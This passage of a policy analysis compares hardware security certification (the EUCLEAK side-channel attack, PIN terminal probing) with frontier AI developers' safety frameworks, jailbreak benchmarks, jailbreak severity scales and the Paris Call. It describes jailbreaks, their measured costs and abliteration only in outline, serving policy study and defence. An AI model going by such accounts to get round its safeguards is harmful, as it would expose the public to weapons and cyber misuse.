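The second Infineon flaw matches a listed threat much more closely. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy a YubiKey, a small device that proves its owner's identity to websites by signing messages with a secret key. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number and performs a calculation called a modular inversion on it. On Infineon's chips, the time this took depended on the numbers involved. The chip multiplied the random number by a second one to disguise it, but the second number was too short to hide the first. An attacker who recovered the random number could calculate the secret key.

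Roche had to open the YubiKey's case, hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signed, and record its radio emissions. The analysis afterwards took about a day, but Roche expected to cut that to less than an hour with more work. The attacker must repeat the recording for every website, because the device uses a different key for each. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because they protect against the far more common danger of fake login pages.

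Adding a threat to the profile would have made no difference, because the profile already covered this kind of attack. Its first threat is information that leaks while the chip is in use, and the description mentions both radio emissions and differences in processing time. Side-channel attacks, which use such leaks, are also one of the nine families in the catalogue. Yet by Roche's estimate the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at or near the top grade.

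The laboratories also had the source code, which Roche lacked. Roche instead practised on a smart card that had a similar Infineon chip and let users run their own programs, and worked out the library's method from the chip's emissions.

Many of the eighty evaluations were repeat evaluations of the same few families of chips, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually handles a product's re-evaluations, so these were not eighty independent attempts to find the flaw. ENISA's document suggests about three months of one person's work for testing a new chip from scratch. Roche's project stretched over two years, with long breaks, and Roche gave up on it once. Academic researchers had missed the problem too. A 2020 paper on similar attacks described this way of doing the calculation as safe as far as anyone knew. A shared catalogue gives every laboratory the experts' knowledge,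 but it also makes the laboratories more likely to all overlook the same thing.

Roche told Infineon and Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, about the flaw in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and shipped the new version in May, but owners can't update older devices. Infineon had a working fix by July. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips with the library were vulnerable, and Roche did not test passports or other products that might be vulnerable. Some BSI-certified products had the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

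### Which requirements go with milder flaws

Two famous failures can't show whether thorough evaluation generally helps. Janovsky and colleagues examined 1,631 current and 3,725 archived certificates. Their program matched product names to an American database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 certified products. They then checked whether products that had met stricter assurance requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid.

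Stricter requirements were associated with less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly with fewer of them. The table gives some of the correlations. A value of −1 would mean that vulnerabilities always decreased as the requirement became stricter, and 0 would mean that there was no relationship.

| Assurance requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
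| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| The laboratory's own tests | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Objectives in the security target | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Requirements for tracking the product's parts and versions had the strongest relationships with severity, at −0.35. Good record-keeping may not prevent severe flaws by itself, but careful companies probably keep good records and also avoid such flaws. The result for objectives is interesting because the stricter form of that requirement makes the vendor derive its objectives from a list of threats. But the result was weaker, was not statistically significant by the study's standard, and does not show whether the list was any good.

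These are correlations, and the study can't separate the effect of an evaluation from the kind of product that gets one. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. The database also omits many vulnerabilities, above all those in smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws there. The researchers found only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities, one of them ROCA, and left smart cards out of this part of the analysis, so the results don't apply to the products with the most thorough evaluations.

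The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory had never examined. The researchers defend this as what buyers would expect. To show how far a vendor can narrow the scope, they cite a network camera whose certification report stated that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network", so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. They also read 25 reports on updates to certified products that had developed vulnerabilities. Several dismissed the vulnerabilities as outside the evaluated scope and referred to a non-public document for the reasons.

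### PIN terminals

British banks took an approach similar to the chip makers' for the terminals where shoppers enter their PINs. Their trade association, APACS, had its own protection profile, which required the terminals to keep the PIN secret. Visa separately required that defeating a terminal's tamper protection cost more than $25,000 per device.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), by Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge, describes attacks on two terminals common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had sensors that protected the banks' keys, but neither properly protected the wire between the customer's card and the terminal's processor. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached this wire with a bent paper clip, through a hole inside a compartment that anyone could open. On the Dione, they drilled a small hole and pushed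 in a needle. With many British cards, the wire carried the card details and the unencrypted PIN, which an attacker could use to make a magnetic-stripe copy and withdraw cash from machines that did not check the chip.

The terminals had been sold to shops as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, which meant that a laboratory had examined them but no national scheme had reviewed its work or issued a certificate. The British certification body, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, therefore had no report to publish and no certificate to withdraw. The industry kept the laboratories' reports confidential, so shopkeepers had no document showing whether the laboratory had ever examined that wire. Ingenico replied that the attack required specialist knowledge and would not work on a large scale. That may have been true of organised fraud, but it did not explain how the terminal had passed evaluation.

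## Frontier AI developers' own misuse threat scopes

The safety frameworks of most leading AI developers are public, unlike the laboratories' reports on British PIN terminals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had one.

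Together, the frameworks resemble a set of security targets written without a protection profile, and the threats they cover differ from one framework to the next.

### Which harms they cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* succeeds an earlier policy. Meta announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on its Muse Spark model.

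OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The fifth framework in the table is Amazon's, published in February 2025.

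| Misuse | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Yes | Studied, not tracked | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | No | Yes, as "exploratory" | No | No | No |

The table omits risks that don't require a human wrongdoer, such as a model escaping its developer's control, though most of the five also address them. Chemical and biological weapons are the only threats on every list.

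The gap on cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy is surprising, because the company works hard to prevent them. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and security professionals must apply for fuller access. No threshold in the policy requires this protection, so Anthropic provides it by choice, and someone who read only the policy would underestimate it. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, required stronger safeguards once Astra reached the cyber threshold.

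Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other policies deal with the rest. This is a fair reason to leave out minor harms, but a less convincing one to leave out cyberattacks, which the other four developers treat as potentially severe.

### Attackers and severity

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to adopt frameworks, and they differ over attackers as well as harms.

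| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers seeking chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | Actors with low to medium resources | Novices with basic technical training; at the higher threshold, experts |
| Attackers using the model for cyberattacks | No threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
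| Left out, or left to other controls | Cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation | Misuse by employees; theft of misuse-capable models by states | Persuasion |
| Severity | "Catastrophic", with no general figure; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Severe", with no figure; a lower level for some weapons | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
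| If rivals are less careful | Does not promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry | May count rivals' weaker safeguards in its favour | May lower its safeguards, on conditions |

A model might give beginners little help but save an experienced chemist months of work on a known nerve agent. Such a model might not reach Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's lower threshold also concerns novices, and Amazon's threshold for these weapons concerns non-experts. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources, not their training, so a chemist on a modest budget would be in scope. Two developers could therefore test the same model well and honestly reach different conclusions about whether it was dangerous.

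Developers also differ in their severity cut-offs. An attack that killed 500 people would fall below OpenAI's threshold unless it also injured many others or did enormous economic damage. Google DeepMind might count it under a level it added in April 2026 for weapons that could do "significant but not severe harm". Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt a legal definition, so it is unclear whether the attack would qualify.

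Google DeepMind is unusually open about weighing security against innovation. Its framework acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, yet it recommends security designed to stop only insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that stronger security, with its "costs to innovation", is probably not warranted because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt. Excluding states is reasonable if defenders can keep up, but otherwise the burden on innovation is the only reason left, and the exclusion is merely convenient. The framework gives no evidence on whether defenders can keep up.

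Naming an attacker in a threat scope is also easier than testing safeguards against one. Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledged that the company might one day face more sophisticated attackers than this testing could simulate. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the paid participants combined. The company still only aspires to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams.

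### What happens if a competitor is careless

A router maker that claims conformance to the network device protection profile cannot drop a threat on the grounds that a competitor sells a less secure router, whereas AI developers have kept more freedom to drop threats from their own scopes.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

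Under its framework, Google DeepMind compares its models with other companies' as part of its ordinary decisions. If another company's public model is as capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if similar models elsewhere are no better secured. Google DeepMind does not promise in the framework to tell the public when such a comparison has changed a decision.

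Anthropic changed its approach the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required a pause if the company couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

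Anthropic now promises to delay a model for safety reasons only if the model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Even then, the promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for safety. It does not apply if even one competitor close behind cannot make that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the risk report.

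The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic insider, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic did give that warning, but a promise that depends on competitors is worth much less to anyone outside the company.

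Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is also an argument for a shared scope, which Anthropic partly makes when it writes that third parties should ideally govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Until then, standards bodies or auditors might do some of this work voluntarily.

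### OpenAI drops persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. Fortune reported that OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, as medium on persuasion, so a rating one step higher could have stopped a launch.

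OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) presented the new edition as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". To qualify, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would instead address persuasion through terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations.

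The critics mostly addressed the design of the whole framework. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it applies only to specific, measurable risks. Under that approach, a threat can be left out because nobody has a good test for it yet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but, in effect, not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

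thezvi also noted the timing. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after it published the new edition.

OpenAI defends the exclusion by saying that it handles persuasion in another way. But the definition of a convenient exclusion exempts threats that *someone else* handles, and here the same company moved the threat to a weaker control. Terms of service take effect once people are using a model, whereas a tracked category could have prevented the release. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did this to save trouble, because it gave o3 no persuasion rating. Dropping the category may have allowed the launch to go ahead if o3 was close to a high rating, but it saved little if o3 was nowhere near one.

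OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in 2025, but a year later it listed harmful manipulation in the contents of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, beside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). The document, published on 28 May, explains how OpenAI's practices align with a Californian law and a European code. OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework, which does not track persuasion, the foundation of its approach. The new document does not explain why OpenAI dropped the category, but it suggests that assessing the risk was always possible.

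### Anthropic narrows the insiders

Anthropic's change was about people who might steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard specified which thieves the company had to be able to stop.

Before 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

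Anthropic's changelog gives a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

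Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly weakening its requirements just before it had to meet them.

Anthropic's stated reason is a legitimate kind of reason, because it concerns how much the threat matters, but it is not entirely convincing. An employee who stole the weights and put them online would give many people a model without safeguards at once, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared. The company had also set out in October 2024 which attackers were in scope, and its argument about jailbreaks would have been just as strong then.

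Protecting the weights from a company's own engineers is burdensome because it restricts people who need them for their work. That burden may well have played a part in the change. But a company about to apply a standard for the first time also has an innocent reason to reread it closely and correct it. The dates fit both explanations. Internal records of what Anthropic's security team could and couldn't do that May might settle the question, but they are not public.

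Later documents call for stronger protection against insiders. Anthropic's current policy recommends that, once models can automate research, developers guard even against malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive. At a lower level of danger, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic's 2025 change. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 edition raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats. Google DeepMind still relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse, as opposed to theft, by its own employees.

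### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was adding harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covered (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

Google DeepMind tied the addition to its own research on how AI models manipulate people. Two months earlier, the European code had listed harmful manipulation among the risks its signatories must assess, and Google had signed it. Google DeepMind added this assessment shortly before releasing its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November, whereas OpenAI had dropped one shortly before a launch.

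Adding a threat to the scope can't be a convenient exclusion, but it can require little of the company. The threshold is high, and the company calls it exploratory and open to substantial change. The company also argues that manipulation does harm slowly and that society can defend itself, so costly security would be hard to justify. According to the outside analysis, the whole framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. A vague threshold leaves more room for that judgement.

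Still, Google DeepMind's addition weakens OpenAI's argument. Both companies knew that the science of measuring persuasion was immature. OpenAI took that as a reason to drop the category, while Google DeepMind included it and labelled it as uncertain. A difference between their products does not explain these choices, since both companies offer general-purpose chatbots to enormous numbers of people.

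### What government guidance asks for

The British and American governments have both published voluntary guidance on this choice. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, issued its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* in early 2025. Under the principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, including the outcomes they must prevent, the attackers and attack methods they must withstand, and the assumptions behind them. The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough and plans how to reassess them after release.

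The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It recommends that developers write threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, what they would try to do and what harm could follow. The second draft has more detail on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, which brings it a little closer to a shared list of threats.

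A developer that followed either document would produce something like a security target's list of threats and assumptions. This would be useful because readers could see at once that a company had considered only novices, and could ask about experienced chemists. But the developer would still choose which attackers to consider, so it could follow the guidance conscientiously and name only novices.

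### Why developers might be right to choose for themselves

Developers see attempts at misuse in their own logs, and they learn what a new model can do months before anyone else. Some of this information is too dangerous to publish, but a committee without access to it might spend its time on threats that no longer matter. The chip makers had the same difficulty and dealt with it through their confidential catalogue of attacks. Developers' knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to include them in writing a shared list of threats than to have each of them write its own.

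Products also differ in how much control the developer keeps. A company can watch for suspicious users and close their accounts if it runs its models on its own servers, but not if it lets people download the weights. This difference mostly affects which safeguards work, since someone who wants to make a nerve agent is a threat in both cases.

The best argument for developers defining their own threat scopes is that they can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five editions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them changed the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat better. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework in just under two years. Models are improving so fast that a list that went almost six years without a major revision, as the network device profile once did, would be useless or even harmful.

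Developers that set their own scope can also cover threats that their competitors leave out. Google DeepMind, for example, added manipulation without having to persuade OpenAI first. In a shared evaluation that required exact conformance, it would have received no credit for the addition, though the chip makers' looser rule would have allowed it.

The same freedom let Anthropic remove a group of attackers from its scope eight days before a launch, and let OpenAI remove a whole category the day before one. The changes concerned dishonest employees and political propaganda, which are both very old problems, and a joint group could have decided years earlier whether to include them. Models' ability to help attackers and the jailbreaks that work do change quickly, but the chip industry updates that kind of detail separately from its list of threats.

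## Voluntary agreements among AI developers on hazards

Developers that write their own threat scopes can still agree on parts of them, and they have tried to do so through at least three initiatives. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026.

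A technical community under the Common Criteria admits outsiders, publishes drafts, names threats and exclusions, and leaves the checking to laboratories. The AI agreements compare like this:

| | Frontier Model Forum | AILuminate | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Six companies at present | Anyone, through open working groups | Governments, companies and civil society groups |
| Public drafts | Members discuss, then publish | Yes | Text dated the day of signing |
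| Attackers and exclusions | Discussed but not fixed | Named | Harms named, attackers not |
| Who checks conformance | Nobody | MLCommons runs the test | Left to national authorities and outside evaluators |

### What the Forum's members share

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of this information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. The second is "threats", meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. The third is dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. Members may use what they learn for nine listed purposes, including writing their own safety policies.

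Some AI developers have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under a voluntary agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to write guidance and test sets for biology and cybersecurity questions that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. The Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to publish.

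This is close to what chip makers do with their confidential catalogue of attacks. But chip makers also have a public list of seven threats, and certification bodies help maintain the catalogue. The Forum has so far tested its exchange only among members. It plans to bring in other AI companies first and is still exploring how to share with governments. An outsider can't tell from any of this which attackers the six companies have agreed to stop.

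### What the cyber report settles

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) is the closest thing to a shared threat scope. It came out of the Forum's workstreams on safety frameworks and on cybersecurity, and was the Forum's first report on implementing frameworks for a particular risk.

The report recommends that developers identify threats by setting out the steps of an attack, stating the attacker's skills and tools, and looking for the steps where a model would help most. It also recommends testing the model on those steps and revising the analysis as attackers change their methods. This is sound advice, but as with the British and American government guidance, a developer could follow it conscientiously and still consider only novice attackers.

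The members largely agree on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and a model that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. Nearly all the companies also treat finding zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) as a serious warning sign.

Developers agree much less about attackers. Amazon's threshold concerns someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive operations. Microsoft's "high" level concerns people of low to medium skill, and its "critical" level also includes well-resourced experts. Meta lists outcomes instead, including widespread economic damage from scams.

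The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests two reasons, that such groups may gain less from the models at first and that they may pay more attention to international norms. The point about norms is weak, since many of these groups regularly break into other countries' networks. The claim that they gain less was more plausible when models mostly repeated what experts knew. By mid-2026, Anthropic was trying to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding complex flaws that usually only top security experts can identify, so it evidently thought experts could benefit from the model.

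The report leaves most of the hard decisions to each company:

- how much help counts as "significant"
- how well defended a target must be before a successful attack on it matters
- how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold
- whether small amounts of help to many novices add up to a severe risk
- which safeguards to use

It also leaves out ways of preventing jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question. A model may look harmless compared with other AI models and dangerous compared with a search engine, so two companies using different baselines can draw opposite conclusions from the same test. The 2025 report also said that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for which benefits "requires inclusive public discourse", but the Forum's own discussions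 do not meet that description.

The companies don't use the same tests either. The cyber report gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that members cite, and it lists only one member for seven of them. Developers also give models different tools during tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

The report does not bind the Forum's members. The Forum's table of thresholds quotes a passage on cyber operations from the version of Anthropic's policy in force in January 2026. The version in force since July has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the Forum had no way to object.

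An outside test suggests that membership of the Forum does not guarantee strong safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably and get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. It reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but that defeating those on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Grok's developer, xAI, is not a member, but Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, is. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, which makes it hard for the others to argue that the standard is impractical.

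### AILuminate's hazards and users

MLCommons started with a much more open process. Its working group, formed in late 2023, included engineers from the large AI companies, academics and people from civil society. In April 2024, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues published the group's first attempt, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. It proposed thirteen hazard categories and had tests for seven of them. The researchers warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe, so it served much the same purpose as a public draft of a protection profile.

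*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which followed in December 2024. It has twelve categories, including violent crime, hate, defamation, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and child sexual exploitation. The group moved elections into the category for specialised advice. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fall under "indiscriminate weapons", and hacking falls under nonviolent crime.

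This list is far broader than any developer's safety framework, but the attackers are weaker. Version 0.5 simulated three kinds of adult talking to a general-purpose chatbot in English: a typical user, one with malicious intentions and one at risk of harm. The last two had no technical sophistication. In version 1.0, the simulated user still sends only one message, so the scope excludes someone who spreads a dangerous request over many innocent-looking questions. It also excludes an attacker who gives the model tools and directs it to act on a network.

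Leaving out these attackers at first was reasonable, because a test of ordinary chatbot use is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare. As a result, though, a good grade for indiscriminate weapons is weak evidence of how a system would respond to a determined chemist.

### How the grades work

MLCommons sends the chatbot about 12,000 prompts, which it keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. A group of AI models checks whether each response violates the published rules for its hazard. The grade depends mostly on how often the chatbot fails compared with a reference system of two fairly small models that anyone can download.

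| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference system gives 120 violating responses out of 12,000, or 1%. A chatbot with 50 would be "very good", because the limit for that grade is 60, and one with 300 would be "fair". A chatbot would need fewer than 12 to be "excellent".

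A buyer can easily compare two products this way, but the middle grades measure how a chatbot compares with other models, not how much harm it could do. If the reference system improves, the same chatbot can get a worse grade. The scoring also gives every violation equal weight, so a usable recipe for a nerve agent and a useless one each count as one failure, whereas a safety framework is mainly about the difference between them.

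AILuminate is the only one of the three agreements with a common test that its organisers run. But taking part is voluntary, and a developer with a poor grade may keep selling its product.

### Adding jailbreaks

Later versions of the main benchmark mostly added languages, starting with French in early 2025. A separate jailbreak benchmark changed the threat scope more. It rewrites the dangerous prompts using known jailbreak techniques and measures how much more often the system fails. In version 0.5, published in October 2025, the share of safe responses from text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A system's grade on the original test therefore did not show how it would respond to jailbreak attempts.

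MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 of this benchmark in February and invited researchers to submit new techniques through its open working groups. For version 1.0, it planned a wider range of attacks, more languages, fewer errors by the automatic judges and public rankings that identify the systems. It also planned to add prompts that combine text and images.

An open group has to decide how much to publish about a jailbreak that still works, but any researcher who thinks the test is missing an attack can propose adding it.

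### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and governments also need to agree on which jailbreaks matter. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, amid concern about the model's hacking abilities. On 30 June, Anthropic announced the model's return and proposed an industry scale for jailbreak severity, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* CVSS is the security industry's scoring system for ordinary software flaws.

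Anthropic developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing other organisations' software. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Evaluators add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
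- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

If the first score is zero, the evaluator stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which evaluators may raise but not lower. That rule is useful because a developer under commercial pressure would have more reason to lower a rating than raise it.

The first score depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. This makes sense for a single flaw that everyone can already find, but it also means that a careless competitor can lower the severity of everybody else's jailbreaks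 by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards.

Anthropic published a detailed scope for its own cyber safeguards in the same post. Fable 5's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen its use, are meant to block ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. They are also meant to block penetration testing until Anthropic can better control who gets access. Fraud and scams are out of scope unless they involve malware or another cyber element, but other classifiers may cover them. Although this is only one company's list, it is much clearer than a typical safety framework. A customer can see that Anthropic generally leaves scams out of its cyber scope, while Meta counts them among its cyber thresholds.

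The scale covers only cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises a similar limit in Anthropic's open programme for reporting jailbreaks, which does not accept jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons. The article suggests that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. The timing is consistent with this, since the government had just intervened over the model's cyber abilities.

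In November, the idea spread from one company to six. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the four factors in Anthropic's draft. The proposal is the nearest AI equivalent to the chip industry's scoring of attacks. A chip must reach a set score to pass, whereas a common severity scale lets developers and governments judge how bad a jailbreak is without committing either to a limit.

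### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers included six countries and ten companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Of the Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.

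The official lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six countries and ten companies, plus four civil society organisations, and says the statement is open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

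The signers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing methods. If they do this, developers' claims will be easier to compare.

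But the declaration does not describe the attackers, whether by skill, resources or access to the model, and it lists no exclusions. Stanciuc points out that it also sets no shared limits on risk. Two signers could test whether their models help with nerve agents, publish the results in the same format, and still disagree about whether a result should stop a release. The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

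The provisions on checking are also loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could reasonably argue that it already complies. The signers also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which could become a strong promise in countries that have such standards but requires nothing in those that don't.

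The promise on shutdowns is more definite. Developers are to have ways to stop any model they control, including during training and internal use. The text also identifies a risk from "abliteration", a technique for removing a downloadable model's tendency to refuse requests, but developers need only recognise that the problem is important.

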